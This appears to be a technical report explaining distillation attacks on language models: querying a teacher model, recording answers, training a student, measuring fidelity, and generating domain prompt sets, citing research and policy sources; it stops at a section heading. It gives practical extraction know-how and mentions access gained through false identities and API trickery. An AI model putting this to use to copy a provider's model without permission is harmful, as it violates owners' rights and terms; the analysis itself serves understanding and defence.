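# How a distillation attack copies a language model: prompts, recorded answers and student training

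## What a distillation attack is and what counts as a faithful copy

A distillation attack copies much of what a language model can do without obtaining the model itself. The attacker sends prompts to someone else's model, records the answers, and trains their own model to give similar ones, all without the owner's permission. The owner's model is called the teacher, and the attacker's model is called the student. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported such attempts on their services, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* by Toner (2026), who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University.

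A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 tokens or more, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 0.96 to "Canberra", 0.02 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.02 to all other tokens (these numbers are invented). The software randomly draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. A 500-token answer takes 500 draws, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

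The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Customers of a commercial service normally don't receive the weights and have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read outputs through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data. Stealing the weights would give an attacker the model itself, but a distillation attacker has only text to work with. Toner says distillation cannot take a model wholesale and only helps developers speed up or skip certain phases of building their own.

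The attacker usually starts with a base model, which can already write fluent text and recall many facts before it is trained on any of the teacher's answers. Much of what the finished student can do therefore comes from the base model, which complicates any claim that it copied the teacher. Only comparing the student with its base model shows what the teacher's answers added.

### The three steps in one notation

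Write $x$ for a prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. The teacher gives every possible answer a probability, which is the product of its next-token probabilities along the way:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The student, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives the same answer a probability $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ that factors in the same way. The attack then goes:

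1. Choose prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$.
2. Send each one to the teacher and record the answer $y_i$, a draw from $p(y \mid x_i)$.
3. Adjust $\theta$ until the student gives the recorded answers high probability, for instance by minimising $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide the process into the same stages of query generation, response collection and surrogate training, and add a limit on the number of queries. They write the recorded answer as $M(x)$, which is slightly misleading for a teacher that samples its tokens, because it implies that each prompt has exactly one output. The attacker wants the distribution $p$ but gets only one draw from it per query. A single recorded answer doesn't show whether the teacher would have given a quite different and equally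 good answer half the time.

The prompts leave a second gap, because the records cover $p$ only at the $x_i$ that the attacker sent. How the student answers any other prompt depends on how its training generalises.

### What the attacker gets to see

Step two looks like mere bookkeeping, but a lot depends on how much the teacher's provider returns along with the answer. Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" From most to least informative, the attacker might record:

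- **Full probabilities.** The whole next-token distribution at every position, with a number for each token the teacher could have written there.
- **The few highest log-probabilities.** The logarithms of the probabilities of, say, the five likeliest tokens at each position, and nothing about the others.
- **Text with its reasoning trace.** The step-by-step text the model writes before its final answer: 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, together 408, perhaps with a check by another route.
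- **Text with a reasoning summary.** A shortened account that the provider shows in place of the trace, such as "split 24 into 20 and 4 and added the products".
- **The final answer alone.** "408".

The order is rough because probabilities add detail about each token, while a reasoning trace adds more tokens, and the two can't quite be measured on one scale. A provider could hide the trace but return log-probabilities for the final answer, and it isn't obvious that a student would learn more arithmetic from that answer and its log-probabilities than from the text of the trace alone.

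*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives an older version of this ladder for image classifiers. That ladder runs from the logits for all classes down to the single most likely label. It doesn't include reasoning, because a classifier produces no text before its label.

The teacher's owner has everything on the list, as well as the model's internal activations. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, unauthorised distillers often have only the teacher's outputs, and companies that sell reasoning models typically hide the full trace.

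### From compression to theft

Training one model to imitate another began as a way to save computing power. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted the accuracy of large ensembles, in which many models combine their predictions, on devices as small as hearing aids. They "compressed" the ensembles into smaller, faster models, usually with little loss in performance.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named a variant of the idea "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained a small network to match a large network's probabilities for all the classes, using a setting called temperature to make those probabilities more even. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. In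 all this work, the same people controlled both the teacher and the student, so they could read any number that either network computed.

A year later Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, looked at what happens when they don't. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others had started to host customers' models online, and some of these services let model owners charge others for each query. The services returned a precise confidence value with every prediction, and for simple models that gives the game away. A logistic regression on $d$ input features computes its confidence as $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$, with $d$ weights in $w$ plus the constant $\beta$. One query therefore yields one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ queries are generally enough to solve for the lot. Against Amazon's service the researchers needed 650 queries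 and 70 seconds for one model, and 1,485 queries and 149 seconds for another. Both copies agreed with the original on every input they tested. (The victims were models they had trained in their own accounts.)

They also tested a defence that returns the label but withholds the confidence value. Their attacks on a variety of small models still matched the target on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

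Equation-solving does not carry over to modern language models. Zhao and colleagues judge that recovering all the parameters of a billion-parameter model remains impractical. An attacker can instead collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is now called "distillation" in a looser sense of the word. Toner points out that the 2015 method was designed for image and speech recognition, and that one common use of distillation today is to prompt one model for text that can serve as training data for another. This looser kind of distillation does not need the model's probabilities, so any paying customer has the access it requires.

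### Permission is what separates the two kinds

In step three, the same prompts, answers and loss function produce the same student whether the teacher's owner ordered the training, tolerated it or had forbidden it. Nobody could tell from the training code whether a run was authorised.

Authorised distillation is common. Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner notes. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models into custom versions, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a July survey of training recipes, found that the technique was widely used among that year's frontier models. Those who allege distillation attacks also accept that distillation itself is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*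 (2026) calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method". Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, also call it legitimate in a joint advisory of September 2026 that accuses Chinese companies of abusing it.

The boundary between authorised and unauthorised distillation is unclear. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under the permissive licence of an open model, which leaves out much common practice. Academics routinely train on the outputs of commercial models, and according to Toner, most people see this as legitimate if the result won't compete commercially with the teacher. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, calls the use of closed APIs for distillation a grey area in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, from May 2026. The providers' terms generally forbid using outputs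 to build competing language models, but the providers have mostly not enforced them. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI.

Lambert dislikes the term "distillation attack" because it will make a technique that small companies and universities depend on sound criminal. He objects instead to how some companies gained access, by using false identities and tricking an API into revealing what its developer meant to hide, and he would call that jailbreaking or abuse. This seems right as a point about policy, and it fits the fact that the training step is innocent in itself. But a customer who signs up honestly, breaks no technical barrier, and trains a competitor in breach of the terms is hardly jailbreaking, yet is still distilling without permission.

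CNAS's definition of "adversarial distillation" requires both unauthorised access to American systems and a developer working for, or under the jurisdiction of, a foreign adversary. xAI's conduct could not meet that definition, whatever OpenAI's terms permit. In this report, a "distillation attack" is distillation without permission, regardless of the parties' nationality.

Even the plain test doesn't settle every case. In an example from Lambert, a developer uses a GPT model to write training data for a small specialised model, such as one that converts PDFs into clean text. The developer then runs many documents through the small model and trains a new model from scratch on the output. There is no clear answer to whether this last model is "distilled from GPT", and the question becomes less meaningful as the chain gets longer.

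### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

People who call a student a "copy" can mean at least three things. Jagielski and colleagues distinguished them for classifiers, and their definitions apply to language models with small changes.

Task accuracy is how often the student answers correctly. It doesn't compare the student's answers with the teacher's, so a student can match or beat the teacher's accuracy while behaving quite differently.

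Fidelity is how often the student agrees with the teacher, including when the teacher is wrong. Formally, it is the probability that their outputs count as similar on an input drawn from a chosen distribution. A fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on the original's answers. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to cause mistakes, and 60.2% of images made of random noise.

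Functional equivalence is agreement on every possible input. For a language model that samples its answers, this would mean $q_\theta(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$ for all $x$ and $y$. It is weaker than having identical weights, which no outsider could confirm, because in many networks one can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out without changing the behaviour. But functional equivalence is still impractical. Jagielski and colleagues proved that for some networks the number of queries needed to achieve it grows exponentially with the network's width. They also showed that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so no known method does it efficiently in general. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to check.

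A student's accuracy can differ from its fidelity to the teacher when the teacher makes mistakes. Suppose a teacher and a student each answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options, and each gets 80 right. They could agree on as few as 60 questions, if they never miss the same one, or on all 100, if they give the same wrong answers.

| How the errors fall | Both right | Both wrong, same option | Both wrong, different options | Only one right | Agreement |
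|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On entirely different questions | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| At random, independently | 64 | about 1 | about 3 | 32 | about 65 |
| On the same questions, with different wrong options | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| On the same questions, with the same wrong options | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the first row the student repeats none of the teacher's 20 mistakes, and in the last it repeats all of them. Both models score 80 in each case, so their test scores don't distinguish the two. More generally, if the two accuracies are $a$ and $b$, agreement can range from $a + b - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) to $1 - |a - b|$.

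*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses the same arithmetic to warn that high agreement alone doesn't show that one model copied another, because good models agree when they are both right. If three unrelated models score 55%, 75% and 95% on the same questions, the 75% model must agree with the 95% model on at least 70% of them, while the 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60%. The 75% model therefore looks like the better copy, although neither model was copied from the 95% model.

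To correct for this, they train a second student as a control, using the same procedure but a different, independently trained teacher, and check how often this student agrees with the first teacher. Only agreement above the control's level counts as evidence that the original student picked up something specific to its teacher. The control matters even more in practice than the table suggests, because real models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so two unrelated models will usually agree more often than the 65 in the "independently" row.

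An attacker's purpose determines which of these properties matters. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief who wants a product to sell cares about accuracy and would welcome a student that avoids the teacher's mistakes, so a distillation attack can fully achieve the thief's goal and still produce a poor copy. Someone preparing an attack on the teacher needs fidelity, because a weakness found in the student is useful only if the teacher shares it. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes this second use as a "training range" where attackers look for vulnerabilities before attacking the original. AI companies' complaints are overwhelmingly about the first use, the theft of capabilities.

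### When the answers are free text

Counting how often the student and teacher agree works for multiple-choice questions, which have only a few options, but not for ordinary prose. A student that picked the teacher's exact token 98% of the time would reproduce a 200-token answer word for word in only about 2% of cases. Even two answers sampled from the teacher for the same prompt would often differ. Researchers need a measure that allows for differences in wording, but each available measure misses some differences that matter.

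One measure is likelihood, the average log-probability that the student gives to answers the teacher has written. It takes little compute, needs no judge, and is the same quantity that step three optimises. But even a perfect copy doesn't score zero. If the teacher is equally likely to use either of two phrasings, a perfect student's loss (its negative log-probability) at that token is $\log 2$, about 0.69, and an attacker who has only the text can't tell this unavoidable loss from a real mismatch. An attacker with the full probabilities can subtract it, which leaves the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only when they are equal. Stanton and colleagues report it alongside simple agreement because it takes in every option, not just the top one.

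Likelihood also averages over tokens, though some tokens matter far more than others. Suppose a student matches the teacher through a 300-token solution but gives the correct final digit a probability of 0.01 where the teacher gave 0.99. The average worsens by only about 0.015 per token, which is easy to overlook, but the student's answer is almost certainly wrong. The test also uses only text the teacher wrote. When the student generates its own text, one odd word can lead to a context that never appeared in the teacher's text.

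The second measure is judged similarity, in which a person or another model reads both answers and decides whether they mean the same thing. This handles paraphrase well, but its accuracy depends on the judge, which can miss an error in the middle of a confident derivation written in the teacher's style. A lenient judge will also rate any two competent models as similar, so the control student is just as necessary here. It would also help to have the judge compare two of the teacher's own answers to the same prompt, since no student can reasonably be expected to match the teacher more closely than the teacher matches itself.

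Most public argument relies on benchmark scores, the results on fixed sets of test questions. Right and wrong answers are usually clear on these tests, but the scores measure only accuracy, so two equal scores are compatible with any row of the table. Benchmarks also cover only the skills that somebody decided to test. In a memorandum of April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that foreign companies that distil American models can release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He also wrote that the copies do not replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Both can be true because an attacker can choose prompts that resemble the benchmarks and ignore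 the teacher's other abilities.

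## Step one: generating prompts for the chosen domain

The attacker records answers only to the prompts they send, so they have to guess in advance what people will ask the finished student. Someone who wants to sell a contract-law assistant to small firms needs the teacher's answers to the questions small firms ask, including badly worded and half-informed ones. Attackers rarely have a log of such questions, so they usually have to find or invent substitutes.

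### The loss in training and the loss in use

Let $a(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ under the attacker's way of making prompts, and $u(x)$ its probability among the prompts people will send to the finished student. Let $d_\theta(x)$ be the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions over answers to $x$. Averaging it over each set of prompts gives two losses:

$$L_a(\theta) = \sum_x a(x)\, d_\theta(x) \qquad\qquad L_u(\theta) = \sum_x u(x)\, d_\theta(x)$$

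Training lowers $L_a$, but fidelity in use depends on $L_u$. The difference between them is

$$L_u(\theta) - L_a(\theta) = \sum_x \big[u(x) - a(x)\big]\, d_\theta(x)$$

Mismatches therefore cost the most on prompts that are common in use and scarce in the attacker's set. Suppose 95% of the attacker's prompts concern the sale of goods and 5% concern building work, but 30% of users' questions are about building work. If training leaves a divergence of 0.1 on sales and 1.0 on building work, the attacker will measure a loss of 0.145, while the loss in use is 0.37. (These numbers are invented.)

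The choice of prompts matters because real training leaves some mismatch between the student and the teacher. Training corrects the student most on the kinds of prompt that appear most often. If the attacker's set omits a whole kind of question, $L_a$ has no term for it, so the student improves on those questions only through what it learns from other prompts.

*Prompting to Distill* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared students that learned from the same teacher on different inputs. When the task was sorting news articles by topic, a student trained on the original articles reached 94.1% accuracy, and one trained on random text reached 85.4%. On film reviews, the figures were 87.05% and 77.1%.

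### How often a rare case turns up

Even an attacker who could draw prompts straight from $u$ would miss things. Take a case that appears once in 50,000 prompts. The chance that it appears at all in a set of 25,000 independent draws is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{25{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 0.39$$

So the attacker will probably have no example of it. They would need about 150,000 prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one example, and about 785,000 for a 95% chance of getting at least ten.

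One such case hardly matters, but a domain can contain many. If 1,000 cases each have that frequency, together they make up 2% of what users ask. A set of 25,000 prompts will miss about 600 of them, which account for 1.2% of what users ask. The student may still get some of these right by analogy with cases in its training data.

Invented prompts make the problem worse if the model that writes them favours common questions. If it produces the rare case a tenth as often as users do, the 39% falls to about 5%. But an attacker who can name the case can write ten prompts about it, so the calculation matters mostly for cases nobody thought to list.

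### Where the prompts come from

Most published methods come from people who were distilling open models or improving their own. The teacher model often writes the prompts, but a different model can do it.

The easiest method is to reuse questions from public datasets. In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) kept the questions but replaced the reference answers with those of Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta. They call the result task-specific synthetic data because they wrote an elaborate template for each kind of task, such as one that told the teacher to reason step by step. They then trained the student to give the same answers to a short, plain prompt. On some datasets, the students matched or beat the teacher's accuracy without worked examples in its prompt. This suits a thief who wants accuracy, but the student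 is learning how the teacher responds to a different, longer prompt, so it could become more accurate but less faithful to the teacher. Public datasets may also contain nothing on the chosen domain, such as building contracts.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with only 175 tasks, written by the researchers and their labmates. At each step, their program prompted GPT-3 with eight tasks, six written by humans and two that it had generated earlier, and GPT-3 wrote new ones. The program discarded near-copies and added the rest to the pool, which grew to 52,445 instructions. A reviewer checked 200 of them and found that 92% described a valid task, but the instruction, input and answer were all valid in only 54%.

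GPT-3 was both teacher and student in that experiment. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) recounts that the makers of Alpaca, a Stanford model, then used the procedure to write prompts for a different teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The procedure's main weakness is with unusual tasks. Wang and colleagues warned that results on these might be poor, and that most of the gains might go to tasks already common in GPT-3's training text.

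QEDKS, a newer related method designed for model extraction, uses the teacher's answers as they arrive to generate follow-up questions. In the benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), it expands three seed queries into 498 queries from templates and 499 follow-ups, with at most four follow-ups per answer. Follow-ups can reach details that the attacker didn't know to ask about, but they start from what the teacher has already mentioned, so a subject far from all three seeds may never come up.

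Evol-Instruct makes existing prompts harder. *WizardLM* (2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite each of Alpaca's 52,000 prompts over four rounds. In each round, a program picked one of six operations at random. Five of them make the prompt more complex, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, and the sixth replaces it with a new and rarer prompt in the same domain. The rewriting instructions allowed only 10 to 20 extra words at a time because, according to the paper, a set full of extremely complex prompts would harm generalisation. The process produced 250,000 prompts from 624,000 requests to ChatGPT.

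To test the result, they trained a model on 70,000 of these prompts and compared it with Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 conversations shared by real users. Human raters preferred the new model by 12.4 percentage points on the makers' own test and by 3.8 on Vicuna's.

The program also discarded failed rewrites. One sign of failure was a reply of under 80 words that contained "sorry", which was taken to mean that ChatGPT couldn't handle the prompt. This filter makes sense for training a capable student, but it makes the copy less faithful because the student gets few examples of how the teacher behaves when it can't or won't answer.

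### Three methods compared in Kakugo

Kakugo is a system for training small models in languages that have little text to learn from. It is useful here because its makers tried three ways of generating prompts under the same conditions. Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026), in *Kakugo*, used the open model GPT-OSS 120B both as teacher and to write the prompts:

- **Topics.** Sixteen seed topics, such as "health" or the history of the language, each branch into 20 broad topics, and each of those into 10 narrower ones. The teacher then writes three prompts for every topic at every level.
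- **Scenarios.** The teacher lists 30 general situations in which someone might use an assistant, then 30 specific ones under each. It writes five prompts for every situation.
- **Source texts.** The teacher reads the start of up to 10,000 web pages in the language. For each page it writes up to three prompts that ask for a translation, a summary, an improvement, a classification or an answer to a question.

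Early prompts tended to be short and simple, so the teacher rewrote half of them to be longer or more complex.

For 14 languages, Devine and colleagues trained a separate student on each kind of prompt, with the same number of training tokens. On translating Bengali into English, the base model scored 53.5 out of 100, the student trained only on topic prompts scored 0.7, and the student trained only on source-text prompts scored 49.4. This is probably because the source-text prompts include requests for translation, while the topic prompts are conversational and mostly call for replies in Bengali. The effect varied a lot between languages, and in Galician the topic-only student lost one point.

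Devine and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model needs a mixture of methods. The comparison at equal size supports a weaker claim, that mixing mainly protects against a bad choice of method. On the average scores for five tasks, the mixture of all three kinds of prompt was best or joint best on two and second best on the other three. Their final students did much better, but they also trained on several times as much data and on translated conversations, so the gain can't be attributed to variety alone.

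Prompts can also be derived from existing documents. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model writes an instruction that a given web page would answer well, then selects the best pairs of instruction and page. An attacker would keep the instruction and ask the teacher for a new answer. All methods that start from source text are limited by what people publish, and private contracts, for example, seldom appear on the web.

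### Varying who is asking

Persona methods vary the imagined author of the prompt. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) describes Persona Hub, a collection of over a billion short descriptions of people. Its makers built it by asking language models who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike particular web texts. A prompt writer picks a persona, such as a wedding photographer, and asks a model what this person would want to know about contracts.

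These personas are often shallow, consisting of a handful of traits or a brief template, according to *DeepPersona* (2025). Personas with different job titles might therefore ask the same question. Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas are meant to be more realistic and draw on census and other official statistics. NTT DATA used the Japanese version to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and training on these raised a model's question-answering accuracy from 15.3% to 79.3%, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). This gain comes from the whole expanded set, so it doesn't show how much the personas contributed.

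### From "contract law" to finished prompts

The most systematic topic tree follows the structure of a university course. In *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* (2024), GPT-4 divides a discipline into subjects, writes a syllabus for each subject, and breaks the syllabus into class sessions with key concepts. It then writes homework questions from randomly chosen sessions and concepts. For contract law, this might go as follows:

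1. The subjects include formation, interpretation, breach and remedies.
2. The syllabus for remedies has one session on damages, another on sums agreed in advance, and another on court orders to perform.
3. The key concepts in the damages session include foreseeable loss and mitigation, the rule that an injured party can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided.
4. A question on mitigation asks whether a bakery must look for another supplier when a mill fails to deliver its flour.

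A tree with 5 subjects, 10 sessions per subject and 8 concepts per session has 400 concepts. Writing five prompts for each concept and each of five kinds of asker then produces 10,000 prompts from a two-word domain name. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, used a similar expansion, with four levels of audience from elementary school to PhD, to generate texts for removing knowledge from a model. They also found that the intermediate steps made the output more diverse than a direct request did.

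The other methods can start from the tree or add to it:

| Method | Starting material | A prompt it might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Topic tree | The concept "mitigation" | A mill fails to deliver flour to a bakery. Must the bakery look for another supplier before it claims lost profit? |
| Rewriting to be harder | The prompt above | A mill fails to deliver flour. The bakery waits three days, then pays double elsewhere. The contract caps damages at the flour's price. What can the bakery claim? |
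| Scenario | Checking a contract before signing | I'm about to sign a lease for a food van. What should I look for in the part about ending it early? |
| Source text | A supply agreement | Which clause in this agreement says who pays if a delivery is late? |
| Persona | A wedding photographer | couple cancelled two weeks before, can i keep the deposit |

None of these prompts specifies which country's law applies, so the teacher has to assume one or ask. A faithful student would have to copy that behaviour too, and it would never show up if every prompt named its jurisdiction.

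### Duplicates, balance and difficulty

Self-Instruct rejects a new instruction if its ROUGE-L similarity to any earlier one is 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and scores its length relative to the lengths of both texts. "Explain what a liquidated damages clause does" has seven words, "Explain what a penalty clause does" has six, and they share five. The score is $2 \times 5/(7+6) \approx 0.77$, so the filter would drop the second instruction, even though many courts enforce liquidated damages clauses but not penalty clauses. The filter would keep both "What happens if a party breaks an agreement?" and "Explain the consequences of breach of contract", which mean nearly the same thing but share no words.

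Embeddings address this by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *DESIGNER* (2025), which presents a method for writing exam-style questions from books and web pages, used embeddings to measure variety across 300,000 questions per dataset. Questions from web pages were more varied than those from books on most measures. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that asking a model for twenty examples at once, instead of one at a time, cut repetitive phrasing by 25–28%. Presumably, having the earlier examples in its context helps the model avoid repeating them.

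Removing duplicates doesn't balance the topics. If a model splits remedies into twice as many sessions as interpretation, remedies gets twice as many prompts, regardless of what users ask about. An attacker with some idea of $u$ can set the shares by hand, as Devine and colleagues did when they gave question answering four times the weight of each other source-text task. Rare cases need a minimum number of prompts, because strict proportionality would give each of them less than one.

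Difficulty is harder to pin down because it depends on who is answering. *DESIGNER* relies on a language model's labels, such as "Very Hard". Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaPrompts*, instead measured whether the student and the teacher disagree. They drew 16 answers from each model, grouped the answers that meant the same, and computed the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies. If the teacher concludes "yes" in 12 of 16 tries and the student in only 4, the divergence is about 0.55. (A measured zero doesn't prove that the models are identical, since 16 draws will miss an answer that a model gives 2% of the time in about 72% of cases.)

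In a pool of 139,000 standard questions about charts and documents, 69% showed no divergence. Jung and colleagues then trained students on sets of 500 to 10,000 prompts, either with or without divergence, and matched the sets for variety. The first 500 prompts of either kind improved the student by about 1%. Beyond that, adding prompts without divergence made almost no difference, while adding prompts with divergence kept improving the student up to 10,000.

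This is good evidence that size alone is a poor measure of a prompt set. But it comes from models that read images as well as text, and the students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which a distillation attacker often can't see. Measuring the divergence for that pool at 16 answers per prompt would also take over 2.2 million teacher answers before training began.

### What variety is worth

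Most of these methods assume that more varied prompts make a better student. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, keeping the number of answers roughly constant while varying the number of maths problems. Their datasets ranged from 128 answers to each of 500 problems to 4 answers to each of 16,000. They kept only the correct answers and trained four base models on them. Average scores on five maths benchmarks were virtually the same across this range.

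The problems all came from one maths dataset, and a student may learn how to work through a problem as well from 500 examples as from 16,000. Contract law depends more on particular rules, and practising questions on mitigation won't teach a student how long a buyer has to reject faulty goods. The benchmarks also measured accuracy rather than fidelity to the teacher.

Yu and colleagues also found that students improved after training on problems their base models could already solve. This seems to conflict with *DeltaPrompts*, but the sets of easy problems were small (444 and 643), and *DeltaPrompts* also found an early gain from about 500 prompts of any kind.

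Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) reports a score of 46.4 for selecting prompts by difficulty and 45.3 for two ways of managing variety. Combining difficulty selection with one of these, excluding some topics, scored only 44.4. But *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026), which used maths problems generated as variations on a chosen number of seeds, found that the diversity of a set correlated with the performance of the model trained on it. The sets used as few as one seed, far below the 500 problems in Yu and colleagues' smallest set. Perhaps variety matters a great deal up to some point and little beyond it, and that point may come much later for a domain full of separate facts than for school mathematics.

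### When nonsense was enough

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that some models could be copied with meaningless prompts. They made teachers for four tasks from BERT, an early transformer that developers adapted to a task by adding a small output layer and training it further. They queried these teachers with strings of random words or with text from Wikipedia. For tasks with two-part inputs, they added simple rules, such as building a "question" out of words from the paragraph. They then trained a fresh BERT on the teachers' answers.

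| Task | Teacher | Student, random words | Student, Wikipedia text | Queries | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is positive | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 67,349 | $62 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 392,702 | $388 |
| Finding the answer in a paragraph (F1 score) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 87,599 | $115 |
| Answering yes or no about a paragraph | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% | 9,427 | $5 |

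Even a nonsense prompt reveals something about where a classifier's boundary lies, because any string falls on one side or the other. One query to the sentiment classifier began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and the classifier still gave it a score. The students also started from a pretrained BERT, which already represented a good deal about English. When Krishna and colleagues trained a different network without that pretraining, its F1 score on finding answers was at most 58.9 with Wikipedia or random queries, compared with 79.5 with real questions.

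Nonsense prompts worked less well on harder tasks. On yes-or-no questions, the student scored 66.8%, only slightly above the 62.1% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. Using 50 times as many queries raised its score to 72.7%. A teacher's answers to nonsense also depended partly on its random starting point. Five teachers that differed only in that starting point agreed closely on real questions, with an F1 score of 90.4, but agreed much less on random words, with an F1 score of 41.2.

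One teacher could mark questions as unanswerable, and it did so for 97.2% of the random queries. Because the student was trained on so few real answers, it scored 26.6 on questions that did have an answer, compared with the teacher's 82.1.

A modern chat model usually responds to a string of random words by asking what the user meant, and a student trained on 25,000 such replies will mostly learn to ask for clarification. The teacher's useful answers run to hundreds of tokens, and their content depends on the question, so an attacker who wants its reasoning about penalty clauses has to ask about penalty clauses.

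## Step two: turning the teacher's answers into a dataset

Suppose the attacker sends the teacher the question about whether a bakery must look for another supplier when a mill fails to deliver its flour. The stored record might look like this (the contents are invented):

| Field | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The bakery question |
| System instruction | Advise small businesses in plain English |
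| Answer | Usually yes, with a paragraph on avoidable losses and a warning that the law varies by country |
| Trace or summary | Whatever the provider shows of the teacher's reasoning |
| Log-probabilities | One number for each token of the answer, if the provider returns them |
| Model version and date | The exact version that answered |
| Settings and ending | Temperature 1.0; the answer ended normally and didn't hit the length limit |

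### From record to training example

The student can train on the prompt and answer alone, but the other fields help explain the answer. The same question can get a one-sentence answer under one system instruction and a full page under another. If the attacker drops the instruction, the student can't learn which length to choose. The version matters because providers update their models, and a collection that spans an update mixes answers from two versions of the teacher.

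A training example for a reasoning model usually consists of a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, as in the open datasets that Guha, Marten and colleagues describe in *OpenThoughts* (2025). An attacker can build such examples only if the teacher's trace is visible.

Before training, a program joins the fields into one long text, with markers showing where the system instruction, the user's message and the reply begin and end. Model families use different markers, and the base model has usually learned one set already, so the program has to rewrite the teacher's answers in the student's format. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba Cloud trained a small Qwen model on answers from GPT-OSS 120B. They replaced the markers the teacher puts between its reasoning and its final answer with a pair of tags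 that suited the student.

The attacker also holds some records back from training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave teachers harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, and trained students on the teachers' chat transcripts. They held back a validation set, which they used to adjust the training until each student showed the habit about as often as its teacher, and a separate test set for the final measurement. If they had used one set for both, they would have tuned the students to the same prompts they used to test them.

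The attacker has to split the data by prompt, so that all the answers to a prompt are either in the training set or held out. If the attacker has four answers to each prompt and holds back a random 5% of all answers, almost every held-out answer will have at least one other answer to the same prompt in the training set (the chance of having none is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000). The student might then do well on the held-out answers only because it has memorized the prompts. Duplicate prompts cause the same problem and are easy to miss. Szablewski and colleagues discovered only after their experiments that a public dataset they had mixed into the training data contained many duplicates.

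Guha and colleagues also removed training questions that closely resembled their benchmark questions, and didn't look at four other benchmarks until they had finished designing their dataset. An attacker who mainly wants high benchmark scores has little reason to do either.

### One draw from many possible answers

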